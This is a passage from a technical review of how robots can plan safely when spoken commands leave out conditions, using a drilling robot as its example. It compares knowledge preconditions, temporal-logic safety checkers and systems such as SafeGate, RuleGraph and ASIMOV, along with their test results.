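
The drilling action can then require knowledge, with "known-clear" as its precondition instead of "no person near". Such requirements are called knowledge preconditions, an idea that goes back to Robert Moore's work on the logic of knowledge and action around 1980. In one of Moore's examples, dialling the combination opens a safe, but only somebody who knows the combination can carry out that plan. Anyone else must first find it out, for example by reading it from a piece of paper.

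An action whose purpose is to provide information is a sensing action. For the drill, it could be:

```
(:action look-for-people
  :parameters (?p - panel)
  :precondition (and (not (known-clear ?p))
                     (not (known-occupied ?p)))
  :effect (oneof (known-clear ?p)
                 (known-occupied ?p)))
```

The word "oneof", from an extension of PDDL, marks an outcome that the planner can't choose. The precondition follows Zhao and colleagues' rule that the robot looks only when the answer is unknown, so it doesn't keep checking what it has already established.

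Suppose the robot is holding the drill, a switch has confirmed that the clamp is closed, and the camera has found no hole at the centre. The record contains nothing about people. Drilling requires "known-clear", so the planner has the robot look for people first, and the plan branches on the result.

If the camera covers the whole area within reach of the bit and finds nobody, the robot records "known-clear". Every precondition now holds, so it drills the hole and withdraws the bit.

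If the camera finds a colleague steadying the panel by hand, the robot records "known-occupied". Drilling remains ruled out, and the planner searches for an action that could change that. If the engineer has supplied an action for asking people to step back, the robot uses it. If the planner finds no suitable action, the robot reports failure and tells the person who gave the order that somebody is too close.

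The safer effect for that request is to delete "known-occupied" and add nothing. The area becomes unknown again, so the robot can take a second look, and it drills only if that look finds nobody. If the request instead added "known-clear", the intended result of asking, the robot would drill straight after speaking, whether or not the colleague had moved. After a fixed number of looks, the robot should stop asking and report.

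A camera image may also leave the area's state unclear, for instance when the panel hides the far side of the bench. The robot should then keep the state as unknown and try another viewpoint or ask somebody. Zhao and colleagues likewise update a fact only when the vision-language model that reads the images can determine it with confidence.

More than a decade ago, the planner that Cantrell and colleagues used already had a sensing action for people. An operator could order the robot to report any injured people it found in the building. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner would have concluded that there were none, so the engineers exempted people from the assumption and gave the planner an action to search for them room by room. The purpose was to find people who needed help, but a drill could use the same exemption.

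### What happens when robots plan to look

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks that used real photographs, with ten runs of each. In one task, the robot had to clear out a closed drawer without knowing what was in it. In another, it had to weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones. Their method succeeded in 80% of drawer runs and 70% of weighing runs. Four other methods, including three that used the same language model without an explicit "unknown", succeeded in at most 10% of runs on either task.

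In the remaining task, the robot had to move cups that were already in plain view, so it could take extra looks but didn't need any. Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded in the fewest possible steps in every run. One rival method also succeeded every time but took about twice as many steps. So a record of what is unknown can also help the robot avoid needless checks, which matters in a workshop where people would soon disable a robot that kept stopping to look around.

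Their planner makes two simplifying assumptions that would be dangerous near a drill. It assumes that observations are correct, and it relies on replanning when something unexpected turns up. A robot that misses a fallen cup can pick it up later, but if it wrongly records the area around a drill as clear, someone may be injured before the mistake is discovered.

They also assume that a known fact never becomes unknown again and changes only through a new observation or an action by the robot. A drawer stays empty until somebody puts something in it, but a person can walk up to the bench within seconds. A drilling robot should therefore give "known-clear" a short time limit and delete the fact when the limit expires. The limit protects only the start of the action, because somebody may reach in while the bit is turning. Ghallab and colleagues' original language let engineers state conditions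 that must hold throughout an action, but the version for the 2000 competition left out the hierarchical actions that feature was part of.

### Planning for every likely case without looking

A robot can sometimes act without finding out whether a precondition holds. If it doesn't know whether the clamp is closed, it can tighten the clamp anyway, which does no harm if the clamp was already closed. A plan that works in every possible starting state is called a conformant plan.

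*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated household robot. A vision-language model labels each fact "true", "false" or "null" based on the camera image. The "null" label was added because such models mostly learn from images that contain the answer, so their confidence is unreliable when the object is out of sight. A "null" leaves the robot's estimate unchanged, while "true" or "false" shifts it. The program then plans for the most likely combinations of facts, including enough of them for their total probability to pass a chosen threshold.

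Azran and colleagues' robot succeeded in 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. A version that had to treat every fact as true or false succeeded in 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. When a bowl might have been inside a closed cabinet, the true-or-false version kept trying to drive to a bowl it couldn't see. The original version opened the cabinet first, which worked whether or not the bowl was inside. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing "null", because the two versions also planned differently.

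For the drill, this approach works much better for the clamp than for people. The robot can tighten a clamp, but it has no action that is guaranteed to clear the area, whoever is in it. The threshold is also a problem. If it is 95% and the robot estimates a 4% chance that somebody is near, the 96% chance that nobody is near passes the threshold, and the planner ignores the possibility that somebody is there.

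Repeated looks don't necessarily help. Azran and colleagues combine observations by, in effect, multiplying their odds. If each look gives an 80% probability that the area is clear, the odds are 4 to 1 after one look, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three, a probability of about 98.5%. This is sound if each look brings fresh evidence, but three looks from the same spot will all miss a person hidden behind a panel. A second camera on the other side of the bench would help more than many extra looks from the first.

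Azran and colleagues haven't yet included sensing actions, which they name as the next step. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) takes that step for commands that leave information out. It gives the robot a probability for each possible state of the world and a reward for reaching the goal that discourages both unnecessary looking and acting too early. For a drill, the penalty for acting too early would have to reflect the possible injury as well as task failure.

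### What guessing costs

Looking takes time, so an engineer may wonder whether a good guess would be enough. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that planned only from observed facts with models that filled in the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. In one test, a text game, the player must find a way through nine rooms without a map. The table gives averages per problem for the longest routes, of five or six moves, across three models that wrote their plans directly.

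| Strategy | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed facts only | 0.07 | 6.62 |
| Guess the missing facts | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| Guess with the help of statistics about the layout | 2.87 | 3.87 |

Every method eventually solved all of these problems. Guessing without statistics saved little more than one call to the model and caused about four failed attempts. Accurate statistics made guessing much more efficient, but it still failed almost three times per problem. Models that translated the problem into PDDL treated highly probable connections between rooms almost as facts. A workshop robot might make the same mistake with the statement "there is usually nobody at the bench".

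Huang and colleagues recommend sticking to observed facts when failures are costly or irreversible. The case for this is probably stronger for robots than their game suggests, because a failed attempt in the game only produces an error message and leaves the player where it was, while a robot that wrongly assumes a person's hand is clear of a drill could injure them.

Relying on observed facts did not prevent every error. One model that used PDDL often failed because it hadn't updated the player's location and so planned from an outdated one. Outdated facts like this accounted for about 96% of its failures in the version without a map, which is another reason to give "known-clear" a time limit.

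### How fast branching plans grow

The usual objection to planning with unknowns is that the plans can get too large. Each look with two possible results can double the number of cases, so a plan with ten looks could have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endings. The worst case for Azran and colleagues' method also grows exponentially with the number of facts, but in practice their robot spends most of its time waiting for the vision-language model.

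A plan grows much more slowly with each protective check if a failed check ends the attempt. Suppose the robot must check ten conditions and will report the problem without drilling if any fails. The plan then has eleven endings, one for each possible failure and one for the finished hole. The plan is larger if the robot tries to fix each problem, but many of the added branches rejoin. Once the clamp is tight, the rest of the plan is the same whether the robot found it tight or tightened it.

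Zhao and colleagues avoid building the full tree. Their program splits each observation into two imaginary actions, one for each result, and lets the planner choose whichever result suits the plan. The planner then produces a single sequence, such as looking, finding nobody and drilling. The robot looks, records what the camera found, and makes a new plan if that differs from the assumed result. It can't drill on the assumption alone, because drilling still requires "known-clear" and only a real observation can record that.

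This shortcut works less well when a step can't be undone. Suppose the job is to cut a panel to size and then drill it, and only the drilling action requires the robot to know that the panel is the right material. An optimistic planner could schedule the cut before the check, and a panel of the wrong material would be ruined before the robot found out. The engineer can prevent this by making the same knowledge a precondition of the cut.

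## Safety rules and contracts that cover the whole plan

A precondition only has to hold when an action starts. Suppose a robot is told, "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel." It drills the hole, lays the drill on the bench with the bit still turning, and drives off to fetch another panel. No step violates a precondition, because the only precondition for laying down a drill is that the robot is holding it. The danger comes from the combination of steps, and it remains after the hole is drilled.

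The case for whole-plan rules is that an engineer should write each safety requirement once, in terms of the danger, and a program should impose it on every plan. For example, one rule could cover turning tools near people, whichever action comes next. Without it, the engineer would have to add "the bit has stopped" to the preconditions for laying the drill down, handing it over and driving away with it, then add similar preconditions for the saw, the sander and every new skill that somebody taught the robot. With whole-plan rules, the number of rules depends on how many kinds of danger there are, and a new skill gets the same protection as the old ones.

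Obi and colleagues count a command as safe only if none of the states the robot passes through is a foreseeable hazardous situation.

### Whenever the oven is on, it is later turned off

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for order in time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from now on", and F means "now or at some later point". Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, a method for testing the safety of household robots, give this example:

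G(OvenOn → F OvenOff)

At every point in the plan, if the oven is on, there must be a later point at which it is off.

A checker can test a plan against this formula without moving the robot. It starts from the current state, applies the effects of each action in turn, and records whether the oven is on after each step. It also tracks whether the oven still has to be turned off.

| Step | Oven after the step | Still to be turned off |
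|---|---|---|
| Put the food in | off | no |
| Switch the oven on | on | yes |
| Take the food out | on | yes |
| Switch the oven off | off | no |

The plan passes because the last entry is "no". Without the fourth step, the last entry would be "yes" and the checker would reject the plan. A program can turn any formula of this kind into a similar set of notes, called an automaton. Zhan and colleagues' checker took about a second with 500 rules, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

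A plan has an end, so "later" has to mean "before the plan ends". *ShieldAgent* (2025), which checks AI agents against safety policies, defines the operators this way. In one of Zhan and colleagues' sample tasks, the goal is to have the oven on with a saucepan on top, and the rules include the oven formula. Under a strict reading, no plan can satisfy both, because if the plan ends with the oven on, there is no later point when the oven is off. Someone has to decide whether the task ends when the food starts cooking or when the oven is off again.

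The formula also has a weakness when used as an alarm. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) sets out the standard distinction between safety formulas and liveness formulas. A robot breaks a safety formula at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can repair the violation. With a liveness formula, any beginning can still lead to an acceptable ending. The oven rule is a liveness formula, even though its purpose is to prevent fires. A program monitoring the robot therefore can't report a violation before the run ends, because the robot might still switch the oven off.

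A deadline solves this problem. Zhan and colleagues write G(OvenOn → F[0,10] OvenOff) to require that an oven be turned off within ten minutes of being turned on, and a monitor can raise an alarm if it is still on when the time runs out. They left timed rules out of their tests because household simulators don't keep time accurately enough.

Zhan and colleagues also show how one rule can cover many objects. They write the rule for any "dangerous appliance", and a program fills in the appliances that are present. For the sample task's kitchen, the program produced the same formula for the oven, microwave, toaster and stove fan. In a workshop, labeling the drill a "rotating tool" would bring it under a similar rule and under G(ToolOn → AreaClear), which states the exclusion condition for every such tool.

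### Who checks the formula

Most people who know what is dangerous in a workshop can't write temporal logic. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) let them write their rules in English. GPT-4 translated the rules into formulas, an expert checked the formulas, and a program combined them into one automaton. Whenever the robot's language model proposed an action that would break a rule, the program blocked the action and gave the model the reason, so it could choose a different one. If a rule requires the oven to be off at the end, the robot may switch it on, because it can still switch it off later, but it can't finish the task while the oven is on.

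In simulated household tasks with up to five rules, a planner given the rules only in its prompt followed them in 56% of runs. With the Safety Chip, this rose to 94% before the expert had checked the translations and 100% afterwards, and the robot still completed 98% of its tasks. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, the figures were 34% with the prompt alone and 100% with the Safety Chip. However, Yang and colleagues assumed that the program always had correct facts. If the camera fails to detect someone, the robot can break a rule that nobody may be within reach of the drill.

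Some later systems work without the expert. RoboGuard, for example, uses a single call to a language model to turn safety rules into formulas for the current scene, then checks the plan against them. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, gave RoboGuard an order that included leaving an oven running with its door open. The model wrote G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot from ever switching the oven off. The checker enforced this formula correctly and so passed the dangerous plan. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a faulty formula.

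Newer models still make such mistakes. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula logically equivalent to the correct one 76.4% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 71.4% of the time. In a breakdown by rule type, the older GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of ordering rules, including the oven rule's type, but only 36.7% of rules that forbid a state. The hardest rules forbid something only under a condition, such as having paper near the stove while it is on. "Nobody within reach while the drill is on" has the same form, so rules that protect bystanders are among those that most need an expert to check them.

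*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, also identifies translation as the bottleneck. One study it covers supports checking whole plans instead of blocking single actions. In that study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by software agents that handle transactions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The study did not involve robots, and the review gives its lowest certainty rating to most of the field's main claims, including those that, like this one, rest on a single study.

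Programs can also write rules from experience. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system that turns unsafe behaviour into new temporal-logic rules and removes rules that trigger too often. This would get rid of nuisance rules, but it could also remove a necessary one, because in a busy workshop the rule that keeps people away from the drill may trigger most often.

### Training a planner with the checker

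A checker can reject bad plans, but it doesn't improve the planner. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) uses the checker's verdicts to train small language models that can run on a robot's own computer. The safety rules take four forms: one event must come before another, the robot must pass through a safe intermediate state, it must not use a certain resource, or it must carry out an inspection.

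They began with a planning puzzle and a plan that solved it, then added a rule that this plan broke. They kept the puzzle only if another plan could satisfy the rule. The models first learned from the valid plans and then practised by trial and error, with scores based on the checker's results. A plan that broke a safety rule scored lower than a safe plan that failed to reach the goal.

The three trained models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, produced valid plans for 70.5% to 76.0% of the test puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 for 31.0%, but both had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. The gap is also little evidence about safety, because GPT-5.6 Sol broke an action's precondition in 73.0% of cases, and the checker stops at the first fault, so it never tested those plans against the safety rules.

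Models evidently need training examples in which the usual plan is wrong. When Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model on plans for puzzles without rules, 80.0% of the plans that reached the goal broke a rule. That share was 5.4% when a rule changed the solution in half of the training puzzles, and 0.8% when a rule changed the solution in all of them.

About a quarter of the trained models' plans still failed, so Xu and colleagues kept the checker in place on a real robot arm that stacked blocks. The checker accepted 19 of the best-trained planner's 30 plans, and the arm completed 14 of those. The other five failed because the arm placed blocks imprecisely or couldn't reach high enough. The rules in these tests mostly concern order, such as tightening one nut before another. Xu and colleagues note that they did not test perception errors or physical risks missing from the robot's model.

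### Keeping the safe part of an order

Judging an order as a whole works badly when only part of it is dangerous. Taheri and colleagues' test included an order to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The sensible response is to put the mitt on the counter and leave the oven off. Their system, RuleGraph, also published in October 2026, is designed to respond this way.

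RuleGraph starts from six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone, and uses a language model to turn them into rules about the objects in the room. It splits the command into parts and checks each one in the context of the whole command. If parts that are harmless on their own are dangerous together, it removes the fewest parts needed to prevent the dangerous combination. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans in pairs, checking each merged plan against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies all the rules.

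Taheri and colleagues tested it on 97 long orders, most of which mixed legitimate tasks with one attack. The second column of figures counts an order only if the robot did everything legitimate and nothing harmful, or refused the order when no part of it was legitimate.

| System | Harmful outcome in the plan (%) | Whole order handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RuleGraph | 0 | 83.51 |
| RuleGraph with all rules in one planning step | 2.06 | 67.01 |
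| SafePlan | 5.15 | 19.59 |
| RoboGuard | 9.28 | 16.49 |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 orders in a separate harmless set, so refusing everything doesn't explain why it let no attacks through. Planning for each rule separately mainly helped it complete the legitimate parts, since putting all the rules into one step let through only two more attacks.

RuleGraph's rules are in English, and a language model judges whether a plan obeys them, so a pass is weaker evidence than a proof from a correct formula. Finding no harmful plans in 97 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. More importantly for underspecified commands, the attacks were in the orders themselves, whereas "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel" contains no harmful part for RuleGraph to remove.

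### How SafeGate looks for missing information

Obi and colleagues, who also built SafePlan, designed SafeGate to deal with missing information before the robot has a plan. It was new in April 2026. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and a list of the robot's abilities. It then looks for hazards at three levels. At the task level it considers only the command, at the deployment level it adds the scene, and at the user level it adds the person. At each level it considers four categories of hazard, which gives twelve cells. For the drilling command, they might contain entries like these:

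| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | the bit cuts skin | sudden noise frightens someone | the bit is wrong for the material | the hole has a sharp edge |
| Deployment | a colleague's hand is on the panel | a colleague has their back to the robot | the panel hides part of the bench from the camera | metal chips fall on a walkway |
| User | the operator may lack eye protection | the operator may not expect the robot to start | the operator may mean another panel | the operator may hang a load that the drilled panel can't hold |

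The consequential column covers dangers that remain after the robot has finished, which an action's preconditions don't address. The user row depends mostly on what the robot doesn't know. Obi and colleagues therefore include a list of unknowns in the user's profile and instruct the model to flag missing facts rather than assume they are safe. The model labels each unknown as critical or not. For example, it would be critical to know whether anyone is within reach of the drill, but not which drill the operator prefers.

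SafeGate next matches each hazard to a template from a library that Obi and colleagues wrote, drawing on ISO's standard for personal care robots. Each template lists the conditions that prevent one type of hazard, with blanks for the particular objects and people. Ordinary code then checks the following rules in order and applies the first that fits. In these rules, a "severe" hazard is one rated high or critical.

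| Order | What SafeGate has found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a severe hazard that no condition can prevent | reject |
| 2 | a severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | defer and ask |
| 3 | a hazard with no template | defer until someone writes a template |
| 4 | a critical unknown | defer and ask |
| 5 | a critical hazard that the model is unsure it has identified correctly | defer and ask |
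| 6 | none of these | authorize |

These rules use fixed severity levels and don't weigh the burden of asking a question against the harm of an injury. They are easy to audit, and the same findings always produce the same decision. But the findings come from a language model. If it omits the clamp from its list of unknowns, the fourth rule won't apply and the code may authorize the job.

Obi and colleagues wrote the library for homes, so the drilling command would probably stop at the third rule until an engineer added a template for rotating tools. SafeGate would then reach the fourth rule and ask whether the panel is clamped and whether anyone is at the bench. If the answers were satisfactory and there were no other problems, it would authorize the command and compile a contract.

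### A contract for the drilling command

To compile a contract, SafeGate collects the conditions from all the matching templates, fills in the blanks and removes duplicates. A small contract for the drilling command could look like this:

| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Guard on starting the drill | The robot knows that the panel is clamped, the area is clear and there is no hole at the centre. |
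| Guard on starting the drill | The order came from someone entitled to give it. |
| Guard on laying the drill down | The bit has stopped. |
| Invariant | If the bit is turning, the panel is clamped. |
| Abort condition | The bit is turning and the robot does not know that the area is clear. |

The abort condition, like the knowledge preconditions in the planner's model, depends on what the robot knows, so the drill also stops when the robot loses track of the area.

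SafeGate gives the planner the contract in plain language, then checks the resulting plan before the robot moves. It works out the state after each step, including positions, which devices are on and how close people are. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, helps with the check. Guards must hold just before the actions they protect, invariants must hold in every state, and abort conditions must never be true. If the plan left out fitting a clamp, the check would fail at "start the drill" and SafeGate would record the step, the action and the condition. The planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair the plan before SafeGate rejects the command.

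During execution, SafeGate checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot. The second check is necessary because a colleague might walk up to the bench after the first.

Three features of this design would cause trouble in a workshop. First, a contract has no equivalent of F, so it can't directly state that the robot must later turn the drill off. The guard on laying the drill down prevents one way of leaving it on, but the contract would still accept a plan that ended with the robot holding the running drill over the clamped panel, as long as the area was clear. An engineer could prevent this by making every plan end with a "finish" action whose guard requires the drill to be off.

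Second, checks before and after an action can miss what happens during it. If drilling is a single action that takes ten seconds, a hand that reaches in after three seconds goes unnoticed for another seven. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in robot navigation. A plan to go to a hall can pass a check against entering a construction area even when the route runs through it, because the plan names only the destination. The GARV program fills in the intermediate steps before it checks the rule. It found all 12 dangers that the researchers had hidden in one set of tests, and it doesn't treat an unknown movement as safe. For drilling, an engineer could split the action into short steps, but a sensor that monitors the bench continuously would react faster.

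Third, a halt is permanent. SafeGate rejects every later action so that the planner can't override the stop. *ADF-EA* (2026), which compares systems of this kind, also lists a halt as SafeGate's response to a violation. If the halt came while the oven was on, the robot couldn't switch it off. For a drill, "halt" must at least cut power to the bit, and somebody has to decide in advance whether the robot may then withdraw the bit from the panel.

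### What the 230-command test measured

Obi and colleagues tested the first half of SafeGate, up to the decision, on 230 commands they had written and labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with RoboGuard, SELP, and two language models that had only a prompt. SafeGate, RoboGuard and SELP all used GPT-4o. The table gives percentages.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands deferred |
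|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | cannot defer |

SafeGate was the only system that authorized more than 90% of safe commands and no unsafe ones. Authorizing safe commands matters because a robot that stops to ask about half of its harmless jobs, as GPT-4o alone did, would soon annoy the people who work with it.

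But an underspecified command falls in the last column, where SafeGate did worst of the three systems that could defer. The percentages work out to 13 deferrals by SafeGate and 42 by GPT-4o on 46 ambiguous commands. Obi and colleagues write that SafeGate authorized some of the other 33 because it could resolve them by reasoning, but they don't report how many it authorized, how many it rejected, or whether its reasoning was right. The 0% in the table covers only commands labelled unsafe, so it doesn't show whether SafeGate handled these 33 safely.

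SafeGate's questions were better targeted. Of its 21 deferrals, 13 concerned ambiguous commands, compared with 42 of GPT-4o's 93. With a drill, though, someone could lose a finger if the robot misses a gap, while an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, so it may be better to ask too often, as GPT-4o did. An engineer could also try to combine the two approaches, for example by using SafeGate's matrix to list the possible gaps and requiring an answer to each before any power tool starts.

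The comparison isn't entirely fair to SELP and RoboGuard, because neither was designed to notice missing information. SELP translates the user's command into temporal logic several times, keeps the version that most translations agree on, and blocks actions that would make that version impossible to satisfy. The robot therefore follows the command even if the command leaves out something important. RoboGuard is meant to stop plans that break known safety rules, including plans provoked by an attacker. Taheri and colleagues found that only 5.71% of the 70 attacks in RoboGuard's own test set led to a harmful plan. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 39%, which counts authorized commands, but RoboGuard clearly did much better on the problem it was built for.

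Obi and colleagues wrote the test commands and the template library, which makes it more likely that the library covers the hazards in the test. Commands written by another group, for a setting such as a workshop, would be a harder test. The two models tested alone are old by the standards of late 2026. A current model might detect missing information as well as GPT-4o while asking fewer needless questions, but nobody has published a comparison of such a model with SafeGate.

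In simulation, Obi and colleagues ran 30 tasks, ten each involving dangerous combinations, missing information and dangerous after-effects. SafeGate blocked all 30. RoboGuard authorized 28, and both RoboGuard and SELP authorized all ten tasks with missing information. SELP did much better on after-effects, authorizing only one task in ten. However, all 30 tasks were hazardous, so a robot that refused every order would have matched SafeGate's score.

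SafeGate blocked every simulated task, so the simulations did not test whether its contracts could protect a running robot. Obi and colleagues also ran contracts on a real robot and describe the invariants as a useful shield, but they don't report how many trials they ran or how many violations were caught or missed.

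## Leaving the requirements to a trained model's common sense

Fields, preconditions and safety templates all require somebody to write down the missing conditions in advance, and people are bad at this. Liu and Zhang's crowdsourced data for drilling, for example, left out the clamp. Researchers also leave conditions out of instructions for their own tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an analysis of OpenRUA, a robot-programming system, which found that in about a quarter of the system's failed episodes, the instruction omitted or contradicted the test's condition for success.

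Some researchers would therefore rely on what a model has learned in training. People leave out of a command whatever they expect the listener to know, and that is too much to list. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on its robot models, calls the commonsense constraints of working around people "innumerable". But recipes, manuals, accident reports and videos contain a lot of this knowledge. Training on enough of them probably exposes a model to many accounts of a drill bit catching a loose workpiece and injuring somebody's hand. The model may also recognise dangers that no engineer thought to list, such as a gas pipe behind the panel.

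### How early systems scored the candidates

Nyga, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge*, gave a robot statistics about which objects, places and actions usually go together. They used a Markov logic network, the same kind of weighted model as exePlan, but filled it with everyday knowledge, such as the link between empty cartons and the trash can. They trained the weights on 30 sets of cooking instructions and five descriptions of where people keep household objects.

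The program scores a candidate plan against the evidence, which consists of the command, the objects in view and the background facts:

P(plan | evidence) = S(plan and evidence) / S(evidence)

S is the sum of exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x)) over every state of affairs x that fits what is in the brackets. A plan is therefore probable if the states that include it contribute most of the sum over all states that fit the evidence.

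When somebody asks this robot for cereal and fruit, the plan includes milk, because cereal and milk appear together in the training texts. If the camera doesn't detect any milk, the program picks the fridge as the most likely place, and the robot opens it. If the milk isn't there, the program recalculates the probabilities of the other places.

Nyga and colleagues tested the program on 50 examples in each of three situations. It produced a correct plan 96% of the time when it had to recognise a specific kind of object as a suitable substitute for the one it needed, and 70% of the time when it had to predict where a missing object was. A simpler method based on word similarity scored 62% and 42%. When the researchers deleted the instructions for the task, so that the robot had to notice they were missing and learn the task from a person's description, accuracy was 48%.

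Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning*, used a language model instead of weighted statements. In their example, a robot holding a bottle hears "pour me some water". The verb "pour" has two roles, the thing poured and its destination, and the command leaves out the destination. An object detector finds scissors, a plate, some peppers and a cup on the table. The program writes a sentence for each candidate, such as "pour water to the cup", and the language model calculates each sentence's probability by multiplying together the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The program then chooses the most probable sentence. Chen and colleagues reason that people omit what is obvious to the listener, so the missing word should be the most predictable one.

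They tested this on eleven kitchen verbs. Each test offered six objects, one that people had rated plausible and five they had rated implausible. The language model chose the plausible object in 70% of tests, compared with 62% for a method that counted how often words occur together and 15% for random choice. Its accuracy ranged from 94% for "fill" to 50% for "dip" and "rub". Today's much larger models would probably do better.

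A larger model wouldn't remove two limits of the method, though. The robot picks the highest-scoring candidate even if every candidate is bad, so if it saw only scissors and peppers, it would pour water over one of them. It also doesn't ask when it isn't confident, which Chen and colleagues propose but left to future work.

The method also fills only roles that belong to the verb. For "Drill a hole at the centre of the panel", it could choose a tool from the objects on the bench, but "drill" has no role for a clamp or for a colleague who must stay out of reach. Nyga and colleagues' program could add a clamp if written instructions for drilling usually mentioned one. An exclusion condition, such as keeping the colleague out of reach, would be harder to add because it is neither a step nor an object to fetch.

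*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes SayCan, a 2022 robot system in which a language model scores how well each of the robot's skills suits the command, and a second trained model weights that score by the skill's chance of succeeding from the current state. This weighting would discourage a robot from drilling a panel it can't reach. But an action likely to succeed can still be unsafe. A colleague's hand on the panel could even raise the estimated chance of success by holding the panel steady.

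### Teaching robot models what hurts people

In 2009, roboticists were asked about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into real robots. They replied that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) repeats this remark because language models have largely removed the obstacle. An engineer can now put rules in English, which the paper calls a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt. The paper also introduced ASIMOV, a set of test questions about physical safety. The model's agreement with human judgments on these questions rose from 68.7% to 80.6% when a program revised one constitution.

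Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a reasoning model for robots that received extra training on ASIMOV questions, some of them based on reports of real injuries. It scored about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. This gives some support to the common-sense view, since Flash already had much of the knowledge that the questions test without the robotics training.

However, a robot can have this knowledge and still act unsafely. ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the test, measures whether models can identify likely injuries, obey the limits of a particular robot body, and spot developing dangers in video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that every major model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from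 2025, so current models may do better.

*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* also trained models to reason explicitly about such limits, which improved their results. But an engineer had already written the limits into the system instructions, so this part of the test measures whether a model obeys stated constraints, which is easier than supplying unstated ones.

Google DeepMind's newest robot models date from July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a two-layer system in which a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, watches the room and plans the steps, and a VLA carries them out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when somebody was close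 and resumed work only when the area was clear, as an exclusion condition requires.

A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers the reasoning model's role as supervisor. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping when there is a fault or a person is too close, withholding tasks the VLA probably can't do, and asking for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. These abilities match the needs of a drilling robot much better than multiple-choice questions about injuries do.

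Timing is still a weakness. Hansen and Xu also tested how precisely the model could identify when an event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is more than enough time for a hand to reach a drill bit. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that existing tests of timely intervention, which use simulations and videos, don't measure the full delay on a real robot.

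In the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind forbids using these models for safety-critical work, including in any area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That seems to include drilling near people.

### Beginners' commands and the value of reasoning

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined how much reasoning helps when the commands come from beginners. The 226 participants were engineering students new to instructing robots through language models. They had to get a robot to visit three checkpoints on a 13-by-7 grid with obstacles. Dicke sent their commands to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers immediately, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first. Each model could return a route or refuse, and a program checked the routes for violations.

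| Result on the first task (%) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached every checkpoint without a violation | 22.0 | 51.5 |
| Route included a collision | 61.0 | 31.7 |
| Refused | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Success when the user gave only a goal | 13.6 | 52.0 |
| Success when the user gave at least three waypoints | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The last two rows matter most for underspecified commands. Users of the model without reasoning did much better if they planned the route themselves, but users of the reasoning model did no worse if they left the route out.

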